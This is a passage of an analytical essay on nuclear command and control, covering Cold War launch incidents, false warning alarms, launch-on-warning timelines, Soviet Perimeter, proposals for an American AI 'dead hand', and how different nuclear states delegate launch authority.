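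Standing orders from Moscow also failed that day when Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, although their rules of engagement allowed them to fire only at attacking planes. Khrushchev thought at first that Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had ordered the shootdown. According to Kramer, Soviet leaders concluded that they needed technical devices as well as procedures to control nuclear weapons, especially those stationed abroad.

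Pliyev and Savitsky were under similar pressure at almost the same time. Pliyev had a working line to Moscow and asked for permission, which Moscow refused. Savitsky had no line, so he could ask only the people in the submarine with him. Malinovsky's cable would not have helped him even if he had received it, because it covered missiles, rockets and aircraft but not torpedoes.

### Norstad, Malmstrom and Vandenberg

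On the American side, Lauris Norstad commanded both NATO's forces and US forces in Europe. As US commander, he still had advance authority to use nuclear weapons under Eisenhower's instructions, but no occasion to do so arose in October 1962. The Joint Chiefs let him decide whether to raise NATO's alert level, and after talking with Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, he left it unchanged.

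General Truman Landon, Norstad's subordinate and the head of the US Air Force in Europe, raised his own units' alert level anyway. He had permission from Air Force channels, and Norstad did not know. In *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025), a former Air Force missile mechanic who was looking for evidence about alert levels in the Pacific, takes this account from Sagan's research. A higher alert is far from firing, but Norstad had consulted an ally and chosen caution, and his decision did not bind an officer who could get permission from someone else.

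At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the Air Force was hurrying the first Minuteman missiles into service. Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reports Sagan's finding that officers there had "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them immediately and independently. The newspaper article stresses that the officers could have fired without authorization from Washington, but if Blair is right about the missing outside code, that was true of Minuteman crews everywhere until 1977. The improvised arrangement probably bypassed the usual requirement for a command from a second control center. The officers wanted the missiles ready in time for a war that looked close, which served the always side of the dilemma, but they gave up a safeguard on the never side.

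According to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg, a missile test base in California, when American forces went on higher alert. The Air Force fitted other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads, and on October 26 it fired the test missile over the Pacific as planned. The launch needed no new approval because officials had scheduled it before the crisis, and nobody thought to cancel it. If the Soviet Union had known about the warheads, it might have taken the test for the start of an attack.

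Some nuclear weapons were on aircraft with no second person aboard to consent to their use. On October 27, a U-2 strayed over Siberia, and the single-seat American fighters that went up over Alaska to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

### The Okinawa claim

John Bordne, an Air Force veteran, has described what would be the clearest American case of a crew refusing an order. On October 28, 1962, he was a mechanic in a bunker on Okinawa, serving under a launch officer, Captain William Bassett. The crew had four Mace nuclear cruise missiles. In Bordne's account, a coded launch order arrived from the nearby Kadena Air Base, and the crew checked it and found it correct. Bassett opened a pouch containing the launch keys and target information, and the men saw that only one of their missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union.

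This made them doubt the order. A lieutenant in charge of another crew was going ahead, so Bassett sent two airmen with pistols to stop him. Then he asked the major who had sent the order to confirm or cancel it. Bordne recalled that the major, who was very nervous, cancelled it within seconds.

The Japanese agency Kyodo News published the story in 2015 as *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, which cites another, anonymous veteran as confirmation. Reporters for Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* found this man, who told them that he had been in the power room and had known nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him about it six months or a year earlier. Six other airmen who served at the Okinawa sites during the crisis disputed the story. One of them, Gene Stirewalt, belonged to a team that checked the work of launch crews,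 and he was sure that his team would have had to investigate such an incident. Air Force historians found no record of it, and Bassett has died.

Mindling had heard an earlier version of Bordne's account while writing a history of these missiles, but left it out because he could not corroborate it. He did not remember that version including the armed airmen. Carlo Croce, a launch officer who served at Kadena in 1965 and 1966, told him that crews had no launch keys or pouches and did not know their targets. The point about targets is the most damaging to Bordne's account, in which the target list made Bassett hesitate. Croce arrived three years later, when procedures might have changed, but Dave Cooper, an airman on Okinawa in 1962, also said that Bordne could not have known the targets. Mindling guesses that something unusual happened on that shift and that fading memory has exaggerated it.

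Sagan was more cautious. He told Stars and Stripes that a mention of the incident in the unit's history would be strong confirmation, but that an omission would not be strong disproof, because the armed forces sometimes cover up embarrassing events. That is a fair rule about records, though it also makes a false story hard to disprove. Bordne's account rests on his memory alone and contradicts several other people's recollections, so it shouldn't count as evidence that crews will reject a bad order.

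If the story were true, it would not be much comfort. In that account, the order had passed the crew's checks, and another crew was acting on the same false message. The launch was stopped by an officer who happened to question the order and by armed men.

### Late witnesses and lucky outcomes

The B-59 story is much better supported than Bordne's, because several men tell it and American logs establish the time and place. But Orlov's story first appeared in the Russian press in 1995, 33 years after the event, and Ketov gave his interview 50 years after it. Savitsky died without leaving a public account. The captains kept the incident quiet for almost four decades, and their report of December 1962, which Arkhipov probably drafted, omits it.

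Arkhipov's talk is valuable because he was a reluctant witness. He thought the press was using the story to disgrace the Soviet Navy, and he had good reason to deny that anything had gone wrong. Instead he described how easily the captain could have mistaken the Americans' fire for an attack. The talk is good evidence that the danger was real, but not that Arkhipov averted it, because he credited the blinding light and the captain, who recovered his sight.

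When the story reached an international audience in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Whether he did depends on what Savitsky would have done without him. In Orlov's account, Savitsky controlled his own anger, and the consultation came afterward, as part of the decision to surface. Ketov credits Arkhipov with the decisive role, but Ketov was on another submarine and must have heard the story from others.

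Three of the four submarines had to surface with American forces around them, and none fired a nuclear torpedo, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low. If each captain had a one-in-five chance of firing, to use an invented figure, the chance that none of them would fire is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The outcome is therefore compatible with an unacceptably high risk, but also with almost no risk, if captains under such strain shout orders that they never mean to carry out.

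Survivorship bias makes this worse. If one of the torpedoes had set off a general nuclear war, there would have been no later conferences where officers could explain how the safeguards failed. The crises available for study are therefore those in which somebody hesitated, and a historian who looked only at those would conclude that somebody always does. The bias is only partial, because a nuclear explosion at sea might not have led to general war. Historians could then have interviewed American survivors, and might have recorded that Savitsky fired without consulting Arkhipov.

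## Warning incidents: short decision time and the pull toward automation

Savitsky had to judge, from inside a submarine, whether the explosions around him meant war. National leaders face a similar question when sensors report a missile attack, but they must rely on computer analysis of satellite and radar signals, and the missiles may land within half an hour. Under launch on warning, a state fires its own missiles after sensors report an attack and before the enemy's warheads land. A leader who waits for proof may lose the missiles, the means of ordering a launch, or both, but launching without proof may start a nuclear war because of a faulty computer.

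### Why fixed missiles create the pressure

Missile silos cannot move, and an enemy can locate all of them in peacetime. Around 1970, American officials grew worried that the Soviet Union might put several separately aimed warheads on one large missile, allowing each missile to destroy several American ones. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who was negotiating with the Soviets at the time, saw three options. The United States could acquire the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or abandon land-based missiles and rely on submarines. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), he called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis but thought Washington might be forced to adopt it.

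Planners at SAC had worried in 1968 about a different attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the silo fields to keep American missiles from flying out. They judged launching on warning the best military response but considered it politically unacceptable. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, had preferred to buy enough missiles to absorb an attack. A witness recalled him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

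The fear of decapitation adds to the pressure even when the weapons would survive. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that works for the Pentagon, therefore lists the loss of command and control alongside the loss of the weapons as a reason for prompt use. It also gives two reasons unrelated to survival. A president might want to restore deterrence after an enemy's nuclear strike, or to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy fires them.

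Harold Brown, later President Carter's secretary of defense, thought the ability to launch on warning would itself deter an attack, since the Soviets would gain little by hitting empty silos. As secretary he supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the war plan. In the fall of 1979, William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, argued that the government should cancel the option because warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the silos were under attack. He also pointed out that the American missiles would hit empty silos too, since the Soviet missiles would already have left.

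### A president's minutes

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, set out the steps for responding to an attack by Russian land-based missiles. The table follows his account.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
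| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
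| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to fire |
| 50–60 | American missile warheads reach Russia |

In this sequence the president hears the options before radar has confirmed the attack the satellites detected. Confirmation may come early in his deliberation or near its end. The last American silo missiles launch at about the moment the first Russian warheads arrive, so any delay in confirming the attack uses up part of the president's seven minutes.

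Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to decide, while the Congressional Research Service estimates less than ten. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that launch procedures take about two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. The estimates depend heavily on how long officers spend deciding whether the alarm is real. They also assume that Russia fires from its own territory. A submarine near the American coast would leave the president less time, and Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles would probably escape detection altogether.

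The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other senior officials may join the conference call, but Blair writes that they sometimes fail to get on the line in time and only listen unless the president asks for their views. He also knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general and former head of the CIA, as saying that the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debate.

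### An option that officials say they do not need

The Joint Chiefs defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically during the Cold War. SAC sometimes reserved "launch under attack" for a later response, after commanders had confirmation of the attack but before it had done massive damage. "Launch under attack" is now the preferred official term.

The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning without promising to use it. President Reagan signed a directive stating that the country would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about its response. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) takes nearly the same position. It affirms that the United States can launch during an attack but "does not depend on" doing so for a credible response, and it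 reports an instruction to keep reducing any pressure to launch that way. The land-based missiles nevertheless stay on daily alert.

Ford (2010), a former American arms control official, argued in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* that much of the public dispute over launch on warning came from confusing an option with a policy. Critics said that the missiles stood ready to fire on warning, officials answered that no policy required it, and Ford thought both were right. The distinction is weaker in practice because people under pressure tend to do what they have rehearsed. Blair recalled practicing launch on warning about a hundred times as a young officer in 1972–74, years before the war plan formally included it.

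The Pentagon is now revising the guidance. Officials reportedly want to put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces before they can fire (Arms Control Association, 2026). That would weaken one of IDA's reasons for speed, though the officials who previewed the review in August did not mention launch under attack. One of them, Elbridge Colby, worried more about a regional war than a surprise attack on the United States. He warned that leaders in such a war might have very little time and could mistake a limited move for preparation for a total attack (Gulf News, *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*, 2026).

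Other states are moving toward prompt launch. China has worked on launch-on-warning systems and has put some silo missiles at higher readiness, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. In 2018 Vladimir Putin strongly implied that Russia would retaliate on warning.

### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, within weeks of Odom's memorandum, screens at NORAD (the warning headquarters), SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario, usually described as a training tape, had entered the live warning system. The alarm lasted about six minutes. Fighters and the president's flying command post took off, the latter without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch. NORAD later built a separate facility for such tests.

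The next alarm came from a failed computer chip that reportedly cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command centers to check the lines, with the missile count set to zero. On June 3, 1980, the chip began putting twos in place of some zeros. Screens at SAC showed two incoming missiles, then many more, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers dismissed the warning within minutes because the numbers changed erratically and differed between headquarters, and the sensors showed nothing. NORAD left the equipment running in the same configuration so that engineers could trace the fault, and on June 6 it produced another false warning.

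Robert Gates, a later secretary of defense, describes one of these alarms in his memoirs. Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom called a third time and said that the other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates this to November 1979, but a 3 a.m. call fits the June 1980 alarm better. If the story is accurate, the correction reached Brzezinski about a minute before he would have told the president of an attack.

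The Soviet case depended more on one man's judgment. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the new Soviet warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that Americans starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles, he distrusted the system because the military had rushed it into service, and the ground radars had not confirmed anything. But the radars could not yet have detected missiles so far away, so the lack of confirmation proved little. He recalled that about 23 minutes passed before he could be sure. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

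Petrov, whom people often credit with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted a report of five missiles for the same reasons he did. But he was reporting to them three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very bad, and he later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. The account became public only in the 1990s and relies mostly on his memory and his former commander's.

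On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine, and even a single missile could have been the start of an attack, meant to blind Russian radars by exploding at high altitude. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they saw it was flying away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Some specialists doubt that Russia came near a launch, and Yeltsin, who was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had reasons to dramatize the event.

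A simple remedy for this kind of error is to tell other states about launches and make sure the notice gets through, but governments have not widely agreed to do this. China reportedly gave the United States little warning of a submarine missile test on July 6, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). As of May 2026, the five recognized nuclear powers had not agreed to an American proposal to notify one another of launches.

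Officers recognized each of the four alarms as false before investigators had identified the fault. In 1979 and 1980 they checked other sensors, Petrov considered what a real attack would look like, and in 1995 the Russians tracked the rocket's path. Each check took several minutes.

### How much an alarm proves

Petrov's question was how likely an attack was, given that the alarm had sounded. Three numbers determine the exact answer: the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance that the system detects a real attack, and the rate of false alarms. In an invented example, the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

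With these figures, ten million ordinary days would include 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Attacks are so much rarer than errors that only about 1% of the alarms (99 of roughly 10,100) would be real, even though the system is right on 99.9% of quiet days.

In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given day may be 1 in 100, the same ten million days would contain 100,000 attacks. The system would detect 99,000 of them and give about 9,900 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms would be real. The sensors and the signal are the same in both cases, and only the prior expectation of an attack has changed.

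Adding a second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, changes the result as much as the crisis did. On ordinary days, the second sensor would repeat only one in 1,000 of the first's false alarms, so the two would agree on about 10 false alarms and 98 real ones.

| | One sensor, alarm | Both sensors, alarm | One alarm, other sensor silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day (prior 1 in 100,000) | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
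| Severe crisis (prior 1 in 100) | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

The last column describes roughly what officers saw in 1979 and 1980, when their screens showed an attack that the sensors had not detected. On an ordinary day, that combination almost certainly means an error. In a crisis, there would still be a 9% chance of a real attack even if a second sensor detected nothing, and a president might not feel able to ignore it.

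The crisis figures also depend on a guess about the daily chance of attack. If leaders put that chance at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will think an alarm is 91% likely to be real when the true likelihood is only 9%. Frightened leaders will tend to overestimate the chance of attack, and nobody can check their estimate against past wars.

The other weak point is the assumption that warning systems fail independently. In a study published by the National Security Archive, analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas called the chance of two different systems giving matching false alarms "infinitesimal". That holds only if nothing can mislead both. If one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also fooled the second, a double alarm in peacetime would mean an attack only about half the time. The 1979 error may have been of this kind, because a realistic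 test simulates every type of sensor. Officers avoided being misled only by checking the sensors themselves.

Real false-alarm rates may be higher than the hypothetical one. A White House analyst estimated in 1969 that the coming warning satellites might produce one false alarm a year. At that rate, the chance that a peacetime satellite alarm signaled a real attack would be about 0.4%. He also noted that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false.

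Better software could help. Rana Agahi, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes programs that would compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or spot the unusual readings of a failing sensor. Agahi (2026) also warns in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that such a program may lack the political context needed to tell a launch from a threat. In the example above, a program that removed nine out of ten false alarms and missed no attacks would raise the chance that a peacetime alarm is real from 1% to about 9%, so about ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Officers might also trust the remaining alarms too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

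### Perimeter

Soviet leaders dealt with short warning partly by building Perimeter, a system that could retaliate after they were dead. It went on duty in 1985 and is known in the West as the "Dead Hand". American missiles that NATO began to deploy in West Germany in 1983 could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, which left even less time than Blair's timeline.

The fullest accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on him. Perimeter stayed off in normal times, and the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. It used seismic, light and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and checked whether communications with the General Staff in Moscow still worked. If there had been explosions and those links had failed, the authority to launch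 passed to a few officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

Perimeter was therefore semiautomatic. Machines checked whether the conditions for retaliation existed, but people had to turn the system on beforehand and a bunker crew had to fire the command rockets. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version without the crew, but the leadership rejected it. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but the public does not know how much Russia has changed it or whether the crew still has the same role.

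Yarynich defended Perimeter as a protection against haste. A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning had to choose between firing on evidence that might be false and risking the loss of any chance to retaliate. Perimeter let him turn on the system and wait. If the alarm was false, nothing would happen. If it was real, the officers in the bunker would retaliate even if he was dead. He would no longer have to act on an alarm that was probably false, like the one in the example above, because the system waited for explosions, which are much harder to mistake.

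One objection to Perimeter is that it left the final choice to a few junior officers in a bunker, cut off from everyone, whose indicators showed that the conditions for launch had been met. They might have refused, but they had little information and had trained for only one response. This was pre-delegation in which a machine determined when the authority took effect. A single nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could also have met the conditions if communications failed, even while the General Staff was alive and trying to prevent a war. The leadership would have turned the system on only in a crisis, when an error would have been most dangerous.

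Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack on the Soviet leadership. An American planner unaware of it might have thought that killing the leaders would prevent retaliation. The secrecy does not affect Yarynich's argument, because the Soviet leaders who were supposed to wait knew about the system.

It is much less clear whether Perimeter would have made Soviet leaders wait. The Soviet Union first showed in 1982, according to Ford, that it could launch a missile on warning, had a full set of warning satellites by 1987, and had practiced launching sizeable forces on warning by 1988. Its leaders thus became able to launch on warning in the same years that Perimeter gave them a reason to wait. They may have wanted Perimeter as insurance in case they hesitated, but they did not treat it as a replacement for launch on warning. There is no publicly known crisis in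 which they switched it on and then waited.

### An American "dead hand"

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists who had taught nuclear strategy for the Air Force, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave the existing American command system too little time between detection and impact to respond. They considered other remedies, such as improving the ability to retaliate after an attack, getting earlier warning, or placing American weapons close enough to put the same pressure on the enemy. They concluded that the United States should develop an AI-based system that would detect an attack, select from responses the president had chosen beforehand, and direct the forces.

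This goes further than Perimeter in one respect. The Soviet system would have acted only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, while the proposed American one would have to act within the warning time, because the shrinking of that time was the reason for building it. A system that could respond only after the explosions would not save the silos. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that the president would still decide in advance what to do, much as Eisenhower did when he gave his commanders conditional authority. But Eisenhower's commanders would have had to judge whether the conditions applied, and an automated system would replace that human judgment.

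Most replies were hostile. That September, Luke O'Brien argued on the same website that an American dead hand was unnecessary and dangerous. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's AI center and wanted the armed forces to adopt the technology widely, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated.

The strongest objection to automation is that a program can save time by doing in seconds what takes officers several minutes, but it cannot make the radars detect the missiles any sooner. If it acts on a satellite alarm alone, the 1% in the example above applies to it too, and if it waits for radar, it has little advantage over a president who also waits. Programmers could include Petrov's reasoning as a rule that an attack of five missiles is suspicious, but only because someone had already thought of it.

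Critics also argued that the problem was less urgent than Lowther and McGiffin believed. Hypersonic missiles might destroy the silos or kill the president, but they cannot easily find submarines at sea. The United States could then retaliate hours later, provided that someone with authority was alive to order it or had already given the order. A dead hand has some appeal as a safeguard in case that condition fails. Lowther and McGiffin were right that the whole force's dependence on a few people in known places is a weakness, though an AI that fires on warning is a poor solution. North Korea, which has the same weakness, wrote automatic retaliation into law in 2022, while American officials have repeatedly pledged to keep a human in the loop.

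### Deciding under attack, launching later

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, offered a different remedy less than a month after Lowther and McGiffin's article. What he had seen in exercises convinced him that a president would very likely be uncertain in the critical minutes. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) sets out the four ways a warning can turn out.

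| | President launches at once | President does not launch |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is real | Retaliation as planned | No response, if the president then dies |
| Attack is not real | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call |

He wanted a third choice, which he called "decide under attack". The president would order a response immediately, but submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out only after a few hours. If no warheads landed, the president would cancel the order. If warheads killed him, the forces would carry it out. If he survived an attack, he could change the plan in light of what had happened, which is impossible once missiles are in flight. The president would keep the option of launching immediately when he was certain of an attack.

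Winnefeld anticipated two objections. The first was that the president can already recall bombers after launching them. He replied that bombers are a small part of the force, rarely stand on alert, and may not survive or stay in contact. The second was that his plan makes silo missiles pointless, since most would be destroyed before a delayed launch. He wanted to keep them in case the other weapons had a technical failure, and to preserve the option of launching immediately.

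Blair's timeline suggests that the delay would be less of a disadvantage than it seems. Even under a prompt order, submarines would begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, several minutes after the first warheads were due to land. By then the president would know whether the attack was real, but under current procedures could not stop the launch. Delaying the submarines by a few hours would slow the response without losing any of their missiles, and nearly all the losses from waiting would be missiles in silos.

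The plan weakens the never side. SAC's bombers turned back unless they received a further order, but under Winnefeld's plan the forces would fire unless they received a cancellation. If the president ordered a launch on a false alarm and communications then failed, the result would be war. Winnefeld thought this extremely unlikely, because it would take a false warning, a presidential order, and then the loss of the whole command network in peacetime or of a president with no successor at hand. He is right if these events are independent. But a hacker who could put a false attack on the screens might also be able to cut the lines that would carry the cancellation, and Winnefeld names a cyberattack as a possible source of false warnings.

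A president might also order retaliation more readily if he could cancel it, much as better locks might persuade leaders to keep more weapons on alert. The delay relies on submarines receiving the cancellation within hours, but messages to submerged vessels are slower and less certain than messages to silos. Crews could reduce this risk by confirming that they had received the order and the cancellation, but a submarine that transmits may reveal its position.

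Unlike Lowther and McGiffin's system, Winnefeld's leaves the president to judge whether the attack is real, and it moves that judgment to a time when the evidence is much better. The president must still give a conditional order within minutes. Ford had proposed reducing this time pressure further by strengthening missile defenses and, above all, by building command links that could survive an attack, so that a president could credibly wait without ordering anything. Ford thought this could reduce the danger of an accidental war without taking any missiles off alert. Like Blair's proposal for a survivable command system, Ford's would also require leaders to survive.

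## Comparing nuclear states: who holds authority, and when

American proposals for giving a president more time assume that the president alone gives the order and that crews need a code from outside to carry it out. Most other nuclear states also reserve the decision to one leader or a small group. They differ in whether an officer could fire without an order, and in some of them officers had that ability for decades.

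### Three patterns of control

*Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) classifies states by when officers in the field become able to use nuclear weapons. It focuses on ability rather than authority because the "never" requirement means preventing officers who have working weapons from using them without permission. Under delegative control, officers have the ability in peacetime. Under conditional control they get it early in a crisis, and under assertive control they get it late, perhaps only after heavy fighting.

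Leaders can withhold the ability to use nuclear weapons with administrative, physical or technical barriers. Administrative barriers are rules about who may order what. Physical barriers keep warheads away from missiles, or keep the parts of a warhead away from each other. Technical barriers include permissive action links (PALs), which lock the warhead, and systems that lock the missile. Minuteman crews, for example, have needed a code from outside to launch since 1977.

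| Pattern | When officers can fire | Administrative | Physical | Technical | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Field commanders can act | Weapons assembled | Few locks or none | Accident or unauthorized use |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Central in peacetime, then dispersed | Parts stored close together | Locks that crews can bypass | Unintended escalation |
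| Assertive | Late in a crisis | Central throughout | Parts stored far apart | Extensive locks | Decapitation |

The patterns also differ in what happens when communications break down. Narang describes assertive control as designing a force "to fail safe absent centralized input". Arceneaux distinguishes failing safe from failing "impotent", when a state wants to retaliate but can't get the order through. Either outcome would help an enemy planning decapitation. Delegative systems tend to "fail deadly", because officers who have lost contact can still fire.

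Arceneaux designed the scheme for smaller nuclear powers, and the United States doesn't fit it well. Its silo missiles carry their warheads all the time, as under delegative control, but their crews need a code from outside to launch them, as under assertive control. Washington used codes to prevent unauthorized use without giving up readiness. Other states have more often had to choose between those two goals.

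### Britain and France

Britain has trusted its officers more than any other state whose arrangements are well known. The Royal Air Force took custody of its atomic bombs, including their fissile cores, as soon as they were made, whereas Truman had refused the American services such custody in 1948. Pilots had orders not to use the bombs without a "go code" from political leaders, but according to Arceneaux, only military discipline enforced those orders. Arceneaux also reports that the United States tried to share PALs with Britain, which declined them.

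Since 1969 Britain's main nuclear force has been its missile submarines, whose crews can launch without a code from outside the submarine. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", which stays in a safe aboard every submarine in case the captain loses contact with political leaders. Arceneaux lists four options for the captain: put himself under American command, sail to Australia "if it still exists", strike the capital of the country that attacked, or use his own judgment. Eisenhower also gave instructions in advance, but to a few senior commanders at headquarters.

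Britain, however, does not keep its missiles ready for a quick launch. They are untargeted in peacetime, and preparing to fire them could take days. Delegation is usually associated with fast launch, but in Britain it removes much of the need for speed. If a submarine captain can retaliate after London is destroyed, the prime minister has little reason to launch on warning of an attack.

Cold War France delegated for a different reason. Its army held short-range Pluton missiles, which French leaders meant to use as a last warning if Soviet forces advanced. The president had a code to prove an order was genuine, but crews could apparently have fired without waiting for it. France gave up its land-based missiles in the 1990s. Arceneaux believes French submarine captains can still fire without political approval, but Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist, describes tighter control.

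### Russia, China and India

Arceneaux classifies Russia as conditional. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff take part in authorizing use, and in a crisis Russia would probably move warheads from 12 central storage sites to bases and remove technical locks. He worries that if Russia began this during the war in Ukraine, NATO might attack the weapons, or help Ukraine do so, and Russian officers might then fire them to avoid losing them.

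Arceneaux also writes that Russia keeps warheads apart from its ballistic missiles in peacetime. That can't be true of every long-range missile if Russia could retaliate on warning, as Putin implied in 2018, because a missile can't launch within minutes if its warhead is in a depot. Russia more likely has two systems, a conditional one for shorter-range weapons and one closer to the American model for its long-range forces.

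China's control has historically been highly assertive. The Central Military Commission, the top body over the armed forces, commands the missile force directly. China has kept warheads at distant storage sites, where a political commissar releases them only when the commission and the Politburo direct him to. Its weapons probably also have technical locks, developed either domestically or with Russian help.

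China's move toward launch on warning and the higher readiness of some of its silo missiles make it harder to keep warheads stored apart from missiles. A missile that has to launch before enemy warheads land must already have its own warhead mounted. China would lose the physical barrier to unauthorized use on those missiles and would have to rely on codes, procedures or the loyalty of the crews. Submarines create the same problem, since a crew on patrol can't collect warheads from a depot.

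India also favors the never side. Arceneaux found that for many years after India had usable weapons, its civilian leaders accepted a command system that an enemy could have disrupted, because they wanted to keep nuclear decisions away from the military. China's improving nuclear forces did not change this. Like China, India has missile submarines, which can't rely on stored warheads.

### Pakistan and North Korea

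Pakistan centralizes control in peacetime but hands over usable weapons early in a crisis. India's army is much stronger, and Pakistan wants India to believe that even a limited invasion might lead to nuclear use. Short-range weapons support that threat, but they have to be near the fighting, where Indian troops might overrun them or cut their communications. Arceneaux thinks Pakistan probably gives field commanders some authority in advance.

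American officials offered Pakistan PALs too. A retired Pakistani brigadier, Feroz Hassan Khan, told Arceneaux that his country refused because it suspected the United States wanted to plant technology that would disable the weapons. Pakistan built its own version, which crews may be able to bypass in a crisis.

Evidence on North Korea is much thinner. The ruling party's military committee apparently holds the warheads until the leader, Kim Jong Un, releases them, and there is no sign of coded locks. North Korea's doctrine stresses striking first, and its state news agency reported in 2016 that the weapons must be ready to fire at "any moment". Arceneaux infers from this a system of conditional control, in which Kim would hand over weapons early in a crisis.

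In September 2022 North Korea passed a law giving its president "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. The law also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow automatically and immediately, under a plan decided beforehand. The two provisions are compatible because Kim decides in advance what should happen if he is killed. "Automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders, much as a British captain has his letter. There is no public evidence that a machine would give the order. Unlike the Soviet Union with Perimeter, North Korea announced its arrangement, which makes sense if the aim is to deter an attack on Kim.

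### Why the arrangements differ

Arceneaux explains the differences by asking three questions in order. Does the state face a nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces? Do coups, rebellion or mass protest threaten the regime? If the answer to both is no, how much autonomy do the armed forces have? The table gives his answers, including those for apartheid South Africa, which built a few weapons and later dismantled them.

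| State | Stronger enemy nearby | Threat to regime | Military autonomy | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France to 1991 | Yes | No | Not needed | Delegative | Delegative |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Conditional | Conditional |
| North Korea | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Conditional | Too little evidence |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Not needed | Assertive | Assertive |
| Britain | No | No | High | Delegative | Delegative |
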